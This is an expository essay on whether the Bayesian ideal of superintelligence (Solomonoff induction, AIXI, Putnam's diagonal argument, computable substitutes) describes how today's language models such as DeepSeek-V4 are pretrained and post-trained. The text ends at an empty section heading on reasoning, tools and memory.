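# Does the Bayesian picture of superintelligence match how AI systems are built?

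## What is the Bayesian picture of a superintelligence?

The word "superintelligence" usually means a mind or machine that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. One tradition in computer science and philosophy describes such a mind through a mathematical ideal, a reasoner that considers every explanation of its data that a computer could run. It starts by giving simpler explanations more credence, then revises those credences by the rules of probability as data arrive. The researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out the core of the theory in the 1960s. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "Bayesian superintelligence" for a mind of this kind.

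Engineers build today's strongest AI systems by adjusting neural networks on large collections of data until their predictions improve. Nobody programs the ideal reasoner into them. People disagree about whether the ideal is still relevant to these systems, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly the ideal is.

### Bayes' rule and the mixture

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D:

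$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data are observed, and P(H | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The denominator is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses considered, which makes the posteriors add up to one.

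Suppose a drawer holds four coins, three of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets heads each time. The prior probability is 3/4 that the coin is fair and 1/4 that it is two-headed. A fair coin produces three heads with probability 1/8, and a two-headed coin does so with probability 1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 3/32 for the fair coin and 8/32 for the two-headed one, so the posteriors are 3/11 and 8/11.

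The Bayesian probability that the fourth toss also lands heads is the average of the two predictions, each weighted by its posterior: 3/11 × 1/2 + 8/11 × 1 = 19/22, or about 0.86. A predictor that works this way is called a Bayesian mixture, and it never has to decide which coin is on the table. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), a long defence of Solomonoff's theory, stresses this feature because it means that good prediction doesn't require identifying the true hypothesis.

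The rule is uncontroversial. It follows from the axioms of probability, and people who don't consider themselves Bayesians use it too. The hard part is choosing the hypotheses and assigning each one a probability before seeing any data. A hypothesis left off the list can never gain credence. If the drawer held an unlisted coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the reasoner above would never come to believe in it, no matter how many times it was tossed.

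### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff proposed putting every computer program on the list. A program here is a finite string of bits run on a universal computer, a fixed machine that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that such a machine is possible. Any program whose output begins with the data seen so far counts as an explanation of those data, and whatever it prints next is its prediction.

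Programs also give a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the fixed universal computer. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern and the program has to contain every toss.

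An object's complexity depends on which universal computer one fixes. Since any such computer can simulate any other with a translating program, the object's complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of that program. Rathmanner and Hutter think this settles the matter for practical purposes as long as the machine is "natural", though they concede that nobody has rigorously defined a natural machine. Sterkenburg (2026) is less satisfied in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosopher's critical survey of the theory. For any two fixed machines, the difference per bit of data shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but for a particular string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. The choice of machine therefore matters little with enough data, but may determine the result when there is little data.

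The universal prior gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every added bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this rule without assuming a preference for simplicity. They treat all bit strings of some large length L as equally likely programs, each with weight 2⁻ᴸ. A program that needs only the first n bits runs the same way whatever the other L − n bits are, so it appears in 2ᴸ⁻ⁿ of the strings, and its copies have a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore has about a thousand times as many copies.

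Adding up these weights gives the central quantity of the theory, the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

U is the universal computer, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and x* stands for any output that starts with x. The sum counts each program once, leaving out any bits at its end that aren't needed to produce x. M(x) is also the probability that the computer's output will begin with x if its input is coin tosses instead of a program. Given the data x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x). Solomonoff induction is prediction by this rule.

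In a toy case, the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them: a 6-bit program that repeats 01, and a 12-bit program that prints 0101 and then a 1. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/4096, a ratio of 64 to 1. The first program predicts a 0, so the next bit is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 0.985. If the second program were only 7 bits long, that probability would be 2/3. If the next bit is instead a 1, the 6-bit program is wrong and drops out of the sum permanently, which leaves the 12-bit program with all the weight. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no computer can calculate it exactly.

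The theory also allows for worlds that involve chance. A program can compute probabilities, such as a probability of one half for each value of the next bit. Giving every such probabilistic hypothesis ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)) produces a Bayesian mixture over all of them. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this mixture and M agree up to a constant factor.

They also see the result as reconciling two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. The universal prior keeps all of these theories and gives the simpler ones more weight. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the theory's success. The same family of predictors results if the random bits fed to the machine come from a quite different source than fair coin tosses, and then the neat link between a program's length and its weight disappears. All versions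 share the feature the proofs use, which is that no computable hypothesis has weight zero. Sterkenburg's reading of the theorems seems right. Simplicity still governs how fast the predictor learns, because a hypothesis with a tiny starting weight needs more evidence to outweigh the others.

### What the mixture guarantees

The standard way to score a probabilistic predictor is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base 2, the unit is the bit. In the toy case, the predictor loses about 0.02 bits if a 0 follows and about 6 bits if a 1 does. Computers also measure files in bits, and the two measures are related. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that a predictor that gives an outcome probability p yields a code that describes the outcome in roughly log(1/p) bits. A predictor with low total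 loss is therefore a good compressor, and a good compressor yields a predictor.

Regret is the extra cumulative loss that one predictor suffers compared with another on the same data. For a Bayesian mixture, a two-line argument bounds it. Write ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to the whole data sequence x, μᵢ(x) for the probability that hypothesis i gives it, and wᵢ for that hypothesis's prior weight. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

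$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of hypothesis i. Their difference, the regret, is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, no matter how long the sequence is.

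In the coin example, the two-headed hypothesis started with weight 1/4, so the mixture's regret against it can't exceed 2 bits. The mixture gave heads probabilities of 5/8, 7/10 and 11/14 before the three tosses, for a total loss of about 1.54 bits, while the two-headed hypothesis lost nothing. After ten heads in a row the regret is 1.996 bits, and with further heads it approaches 2 without reaching it. The same bound applies to Solomonoff's M, whose regret against a program of n bits is at most n bits.

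This guarantee holds wherever the data come from, even if an adversary chose them. But it only covers how well the mixture predicts relative to the hypotheses on the list, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too.

For an absolute guarantee one has to assume something about the source. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, then M's total prediction error over an infinite future is finite. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give,

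$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;<\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

where x₍<t₎ is the data before step t, a runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over data that μ might produce. Each term measures how far M's probabilities lie from the true ones at one step. Infinitely many such terms can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so M's predictions converge on those of the true source, whichever computable source it is. Nobody has to tell the predictor what kind of regularity to look for.

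The strength of this guarantee depends on K(μ), the complexity of the source. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats a single intricate image, which takes about a million bits to specify. The bound then permits a total error on the order of a million, but the errors occur mainly during the first showing of the image. After that, a program that can refer back to the past data needs only a few more bits to specify the repetition, so a second theorem, which bounds future errors given what the predictor has already seen, permits almost no further error.

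Commentators disagree about the assumption that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider it a very weak requirement, because every known physical system seems to follow rules that a computer could simulate. They add that even if the source is uncomputable, M converges on the truth, in a certain technical sense, whenever some computable predictor does. Sterkenburg replies that the assumption is general but is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate. It is difficult to see what observation could refute it, since any finite stretch of data has some program that prints it.

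### From Solomonoff to Yudkowsky

Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence got its name. Around 1958 he began working full time at Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, dates his invention of algorithmic probability, the idea behind M, to 1960. Solomonoff (1964) gave the full statement in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, which proposes four models of prediction. One is equivalent to a Bayesian scheme with priors that depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. The paper is exploratory, and according to its abstract, it presents few rigorous results and leaves open whether the first model is equivalent to the other three.

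Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same notion of complexity, which they published in 1965 and 1969. Around 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave Solomonoff's predictor a rigorous mathematical foundation. Levin widened the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stop producing output partway through a sequence, and showed that this wider class, unlike the narrower one, contains a mixture of all its members.

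Hutter extended the theory from prediction to agents around 2000 and gave it a book-length treatment in 2005. His ideal agent, AIXI, predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2007, Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed a definition of machine intelligence built from the same parts. They defined an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score, more or less by construction, which made it a candidate for the upper limit of intelligence.

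Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies risks from advanced AI, brought the idea to a wider audience. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" could work out deep physics from a few frames of video of a falling apple. He distinguishes such a mind from Solomonoff induction, though readers often confuse the two. He treats Solomonoff induction as the theoretical limit on what anyone can extract from data, and writes that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a Bayesian superintelligence would fall far short of it. A Bayesian superintelligence in this sense is a physical reasoner somewhere between Einstein and the limit. The essay doesn't specify how close to the limit it would come, and much of the later argument is about that distance.

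An essay in the journal Glass Bead traces a line from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic of the mid-twentieth century through Solomonoff and Hutter to Yudkowsky, and objects to the whole tradition. According to the essay, the tradition equates intelligence with prediction, and prediction with compression, and so inherits David Hume's problem that nothing in past observations justifies a conclusion about future ones. This problem affects the error bound, which assumes a computable source, but not the regret bound, which only compares a predictor with other predictors. No theorem about prediction can answer the objection that a mind does more than predict.

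### The vocabulary of neural networks

A few more terms describe today's systems. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which adds up numbers from other units and passes on a transformed total. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and they are unrelated to the weights of hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. Log loss, the score defined above, is the usual measure of error when training networks that predict text. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or a piece of one.

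A language model's next-token probabilities determine both its predictions and how far it could compress a text, as Goldberg and colleagues note, and the same is true of M. One can therefore use log loss to compare a language model with a Bayesian mixture on the same data. But the two arrive at their probabilities differently. A Bayesian mixture keeps a list of hypotheses and multiplies each one's weight by the probability it gave to the observed data. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a single network, with no explicit list of hypotheses, prior or posterior.

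### Three claims

"The Bayesian picture" can refer to any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

One claim is that the ideal is a standard of good reasoning. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this with the part of philosophy that studies norms of rationality that a limited mind could not meet but might approach. The two guarantees are the main argument for the claim. Sterkenburg's main argument against it is that the standard gives very little guidance. It doesn't specify which universal computer to use or which of two feasible methods approximates it better, and no method that a real computer can run has the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He suggests that the remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

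A separate claim is that the ideal describes how actual systems work, so that something inside a trained network weighs hypotheses by simplicity and updates them by Bayes' rule. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor that runs on a computer counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Saying that a network "approximates Solomonoff induction" is therefore uninformative unless the speaker first fixes the machine, or at least a definite set of hypotheses and a prior, and then checks the network's predictions against those of the resulting mixture.

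The last claim is a forecast that future systems, however they work inside, will behave as the ideal reasoner would, drawing strong conclusions from little data and choosing actions accordingly. Yudkowsky's essay is about a forecast of this kind. A system with no Bayesian mechanism could still behave this way, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. And even if the ideal is a perfect standard, future systems might not meet it.

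Rathmanner and Hutter use chess to explain what a gold standard is, and the example also shows how a standard, a description and a forecast differ. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would yield perfect moves, but no computer will ever do it. Perfect play is still beyond dispute as a standard for chess. It only partly describes Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which searched a much smaller tree and used rules of thumb to judge the positions where it stopped. It also supports the forecast that stronger programs will make fewer mistakes, but predicting which mistakes a given program will keep making requires looking at how that program works.

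## Can the ideal predictor be built?

A computer with enough time and memory could finish the search needed to play perfect chess, but no program can compute Solomonoff induction, however long it runs. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam criticized Carnap's inductive logic, which was an attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam made two demands of any such formula. It should eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to calculate its values. Putnam proved that no formula meets both demands.

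The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence to defeat it, one bit at a time. At each step, the predictor gives a probability that the next bit is a 1, based on the bits so far. If that probability is below one half, the next bit is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. The predictor therefore gives every bit in the sequence a probability of at most one half. Since the predictor is computable, a program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is a computable pattern even though the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

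Laplace's rule of succession is an easy predictor to try this on. After s ones in n bits, it gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the rule from a Bayesian mixture over all possible biases of a coin, with every bias equally likely at the start. Before any data, the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so the recipe writes a 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the recipe writes a 1. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the recipe writes another 0. The result is the simple alternating sequence 010101…, which Laplace's rule never learns to predict because it counts the ones and ignores their order.

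A cleverer predictor would learn to alternate, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence for it. On that sequence the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol, while the program that prints the sequence loses nothing, so the regret grows without limit. A Bayesian mixture has limited regret against every hypothesis on its list, so every computable mixture leaves some computable pattern off its list.

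Carnap rejected the demand that the formula detect every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that puts red objects at the prime-numbered positions in a series, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws of "finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam held that scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate reconstruction of their reasoning must be able to establish it too.

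Putnam also thought that ordinary science escapes the argument. Scientists propose theories and rely on the earliest one that still fits the data. This procedure will settle on any true computable theory that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg argues that the procedure is in the same position as the Bayesian method, and that seems right. It works only if somebody proposes the right theory, and any fixed, computable rule for proposing theories would miss some computable theories.

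### Approximation from below

The mixture over all computable hypotheses exists as a mathematical object, and it converges on every computable pattern. A computer can't calculate it because no program can list exactly those hypotheses that always give another prediction. To make that list, a program would have to tell whether any given program will stall, which is impossible in general.

Solomonoff and Levin get around this by including programs that stall. A computer can approximate M(x), the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, by running all programs in parallel. Each time a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x, the computer adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is to M(x), because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x.

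Letting in the stalling programs has a price. Some of them print x and then nothing more, so they count towards M(x) but towards neither of its continuations:

$$M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x)$$

A function with this property is a semimeasure. If M(x) is 0.020, M(x0) is 0.012 and M(x1) is 0.006, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 60% and 1 a probability of 30%, and the other 10% goes to neither. Some writers interpret the missing part as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg regards it as mainly a formal device for avoiding Putnam's construction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is vulnerable to bets that are certain to lose. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one removes that problem, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*,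 note that the rescaled version predicts just as well. However, no algorithm can approximate the rescaled version from below.

The predictions are harder to compute than M itself. The probability of a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As computation continues, the running totals for M(x1) and M(x) can only rise, but their ratio can move either way. Suppose the totals are 0.004 and 0.010, which gives an estimate of 40%. If a program that prints x0 then finishes, it raises the second total to 0.016, and the estimate drops to 25%. If a program that prints x1 finishes later, it raises the totals to 0.010 and 0.022, and the estimate rises to 45%. The estimate eventually settles, but more computing can make it worse in the meantime. Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approximate these predictions from below with estimates that never fall.

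They still think the ideal is useful because one can stop the calculation at any moment and read off a provisional answer, which they consider the minimum any ideal must offer. Sterkenburg asks who decides when to stop. If a computable rule decides, then the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. If no computable rule decides, a computer can't carry out the method. I see no answer to this objection for anyone who hopes to run the ideal itself, but it doesn't count against using the ideal as a benchmark.

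### The choice of universal computer

Two universal computers' measures of complexity can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, a result called the invariance theorem. But a machine's designer can make that program as long as they like. Neth contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, on which strange patterns have short programs. For example, a machine could print ten zeros and then ones forever if its program starts with a 1, and need an extra 100 bits in front of every ordinary program. After ten zeros, a Solomonoff predictor on this machine gives odds of at least 2⁹⁹ to 1 that the next bit is a 1. If the next bit is a 0, the predictor loses about 99 bits on that prediction. The 0 also rules out the strange program, so the predictor's later predictions exactly match those of one on the ordinary machine.

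Defenders of the theory point out that any two universal priors give some weight to each other's hypotheses, so with probability one their predictions merge as data accumulate. When critics object that the ideal is uncomputable, defenders answer that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that these two answers undermine each other. Every computable approximation has blind spots, and two approximations may have different ones. If they do, the merging theorem no longer applies, and the two may even move towards complete disagreement on the same evidence. One could accept only approximations with the same blind spots, but that assumes something about which patterns the world contains, which the theory was supposed to avoid. Neth's result only removes the guarantee of merging, so two sensible approximations might still agree on all the data anyone ever encounters.

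Averaging over all universal computers doesn't remove the choice either, because somebody still has to choose how much weight each machine gets. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such an average is always another Solomonoff predictor, though his purpose is to give the ideal a counterpart of training on a dataset.

A bad choice of universal machine can do only limited damage to a predictor, but it can ruin an agent permanently. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, such as doing nothing. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but never gives another reward once it disobeys. The remaining weight goes to the ordinary universal mixture. As long as the agent obeys, the two make identical predictions,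 so no evidence changes the odds between them. In one version, the world that punishes disobedience keeps about 99% of the weight. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth less than 0.01 in expectation, and the agent obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and this one never takes the action that would expose its mistake. A short translating program doesn't help either. By Leike and Hutter's formula, running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most 7 extra bits in this example.

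The results also undermine the definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed. AIXI gets the top score only if the test uses the same machine as the agent. If the two machines are badly matched, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which Hutter himself proposed, is a "relative theory", but add that it may still serve as a gold standard.

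They would like to exclude such machines as unnatural, but that again requires a definition of a natural machine. One attempt at a definition ranked machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but it failed because no stable ranking exists. Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration has its own risks. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent with a proven long-run guarantee has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

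### Occam's razor and the gold standard

Supporters say the theory justifies Occam's razor. Sterkenburg points out that the proofs of reliability don't depend on simplicity, and objects that "simple" means little until someone specifies a code. Every computable predictor corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to the sequences it assigns high probability. In the code for Laplace's rule, ten ones in a row take about 3.5 bits, while 0101010101 takes about 11.4, more than the 10 bits needed to write it out. So Laplace's rule also favors simple sequences, if its own code defines simplicity.

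Rathmanner and Hutter reply, in effect, that nobody can function without a preference for simplicity. When a watch shows one o'clock, it may be right, or it may be two hours slow, or a friend may have reset it as a joke. Someone who thought all these explanations equally likely could not use a watch to tell the time. Rathmanner and Hutter consider Kolmogorov complexity the formal measure that this everyday preference lacks.

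The example shows that a reasoner needs some preference among explanations that fit the data. Sterkenburg agrees, since he holds that every workable learning method has an inductive bias. But the example doesn't show that the preference should be for shorter programs, because on a gruesome machine the story about the slow watch could have the shorter program.

Sterkenburg finds little guidance for machine learning in the ideal predictor, because no approximation of it is universally reliable. If one developer searches programs of up to 50 bits on one machine and another searches programs of up to 60 bits on a different machine, they can't use the theory to determine whose forecasts of next week's weather will be better. Sterkenburg would prefer that developers ask what bias their method has and which data it suits. Young defends the ideal by arguing that knowing how to solve a problem with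 unlimited computing helps us understand solutions that use limited computing. That hope is reasonable, but whether the ideal helps depends on the particular approximation.

### Substitutes that a computer can run

The most direct substitute for the ideal predictor truncates Solomonoff's sum. It runs every program of at most L bits for at most T steps on a fixed machine, then adds up the weights of those whose output begins with the data x. The total approaches M(x) as L and T grow.

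There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, programs of 100 bits. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step, and 40 billion years to run each for a million steps. Each additional bit doubles the time. In ordinary text, 100 bits is only about twelve characters, while Neth's Python program for printing zeros forever has more than twenty.

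The shortened sum also fails abruptly. Two hundred coin tosses would almost certainly eliminate every program of up to 100 bits, because none of them would print that exact sequence. The total weight would then be zero, and the predictor could not make a prediction.

Levin search, published in 1973, divides the computing time more cleverly. It looks for a program that solves a problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a program that reproduces some data. The search runs in phases, and in phase k each program of ℓ bits gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more time. If no program is the beginning of another, phase k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in all. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 30, after at most about two billion steps in total, which take an ordinary computer seconds. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the bound is 2⁸⁰ times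 as large. Levin search also returns a single program instead of a mixture, so the regret guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, weights programs by the same trade-off between length and running time. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the data has the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as adding a bit does. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand. Under the universal prior, the 20-bit program would have about a thousand times the weight of the 30-bit one.

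Slow programs contribute so little to this sum that a computer can calculate it to any desired precision. Putnam's recipe therefore defeats the speed prior, but the patterns it produces take exponential time to compute. The predictor's regret against a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps is at most ℓ + log₂ t bits. On the recipe's sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol, so any such program that prints n symbols of it must take at least 2^(n−ℓ) steps. Failing to predict patterns that slow hardly matters. But the recipe consists of little more than running the predictor, so the speed prior itself must take exponential time on such sequences.

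Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, calculates a Bayesian mixture exactly, but over a much narrower class of hypotheses. In each hypothesis, the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits. A tree specifies how many of those bits matter, which can depend on their values. For D = 10 there are about 10¹⁸¹ possible trees, and the algorithm averages over all of them by updating just 11 nodes for each new bit.

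It can do so because the trees share parts. For each context, meaning a particular run of recent bits, the algorithm averages two options. It can treat all the bits that followed that context alike, or it can split them into two groups according to one earlier bit:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{unsplit}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_0\,P_1$$

Here P is the probability given to the bits that followed the context, and P₀ and P₁ are the corresponding probabilities for the two groups. Applying the formula from the longest contexts to the shortest sums over all the trees without listing them.

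With D = 1 there are only two trees, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it. Suppose the data are 01010101, with a 1 just before them. Under the method's standard estimates, the tree that ignores the previous bit gives these data a probability of about 0.00107, and the other gives them about 0.0748, 70 times as much. The mixture then gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 0, while Laplace's rule would still give one half.

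A computable version of AIXI uses context-tree weighting as its predictor. The method is fast because it considers only laws of finite span, which is roughly the restriction that Carnap defended. It could never learn Putnam's prime-number law, since no fixed number of recent bits is enough to determine whether the next position is prime. The number of hypotheses can't be the whole difficulty, because a sum over 10¹⁸¹ trees is easy while a sum over 10³⁰ programs is hopeless. The trees can share computation, but nobody knows a comparable way to share it among arbitrary programs.

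## How are today's AI systems built?

The companies that build today's strongest AI systems take one very large neural network and search for a single setting of its weights that predicts well. They don't calculate a Bayesian mixture, not even over a narrow class of hypotheses as context-tree weighting does.

The leading American companies publish little about how they do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes more, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes most of how the company built a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek estimates that the model trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests, so its design is probably a fair guide to theirs, though outsiders can't check.

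### Architecture

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a list of 7,168 numbers and passes the lists through 61 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, and another step transforms each list separately. The network uses the final list to calculate a probability for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

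The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights belong to small subnetworks called experts, 384 in each layer, and a routing step picks six of them for each token. Engineers call this design a "mixture of experts", which is easy to confuse with a Bayesian mixture. The experts are parts of a single predictor rather than rival hypotheses, and the router chooses among them according to the current token, not their past success.

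The ideal reasoner's only architecture is a universal computer, and it considers every program that computer can run. A Transformer with given weights does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so in a single pass it can express only a much narrower class of predictors.

### Pretraining

DeepSeek pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text. The main quantity that training lowers is the average log loss on the next token:

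$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, N is the number of tokens, and x_t is the token at position t. A change to the weights that raises the probability of the actual next token from 1/8 to 1/4 cuts the loss on that token from 3 bits to 2. After each batch of text, gradient descent takes one step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

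The number η sets the step size. DeepSeek uses a refinement of this rule, called Muon, for most of the weights. DeepSeek's batches grow to 94.4 million tokens, so a run of 33 trillion tokens takes at least 350,000 steps. The whole run needs about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per active weight per token. Running every 100-bit program for a single step would take about 130,000 times as many operations.

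Training is also less orderly than applying Bayes' rule. DeepSeek's engineers saw the loss jump suddenly, and the jumps recurred even after they restored an earlier state of the network. They found two remedies, one of which chooses the experts using slightly outdated weights, but they write that the theory of why these work is not yet fully understood. The order of training also matters, whereas a Bayesian who treats documents as separate observations would reach the same final posterior in any order. DeepSeek begins with passages of about 4,000 tokens, lengthens them in stages to a million, and makes smaller changes to the weights towards the end.

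Developers also choose the data carefully. DeepSeek filters out web pages that software generated in bulk. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, along with synthetic data from the company's earlier models. An ideal reasoner would not need spam filtered out, since it could learn that some pages are spam and predict them accordingly. The choice of data helps determine what a network predicts when given a new prompt, so it partly plays the role that the prior plays for the ideal reasoner.

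### Post-training

A pretrained network continues whatever text it receives, which often isn't what a user wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training as a way to make the model an assistant that acts on the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

DeepSeek starts by training more than ten specialist models from its pretrained network, in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first learns to imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning). It then attempts tasks, and a numerical reward for each attempt determines how its weights change (reinforcement learning).

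DeepSeek's method samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong answer a score of −0.58. Gradient steps then make the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. Rules or test programs supply the reward when a task is easy to check. For other tasks, the model itself grades the answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to grade well.

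The specialists then teach a single student network. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for every token towards the specialists' probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where π_θ is the student, π_i is specialist i, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. The developers set the factors w_i according to how important they consider each specialist. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a more direct method for a model with 375 billion weights, which merges the weights of separately trained specialists and then fine-tunes the result. A Bayesian would keep all the specialists and average their predictions. Both of these methods produce one network.

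Other developers build their systems in broadly the same way. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six stages, from pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens to reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describe reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a system act as its developers intend).

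AIXI observes rewards as part of its data, predicts future ones and acts to increase them. Reinforcement learning instead uses rewards to change a language model's weights, and the finished model doesn't have to receive or predict any reward. This training also changes what the model's output probabilities mean. They are forecasts of the next token in a text after pretraining alone, but reinforcement learning makes them also reflect which answers earned rewards.

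### Reasoning, tools and memory

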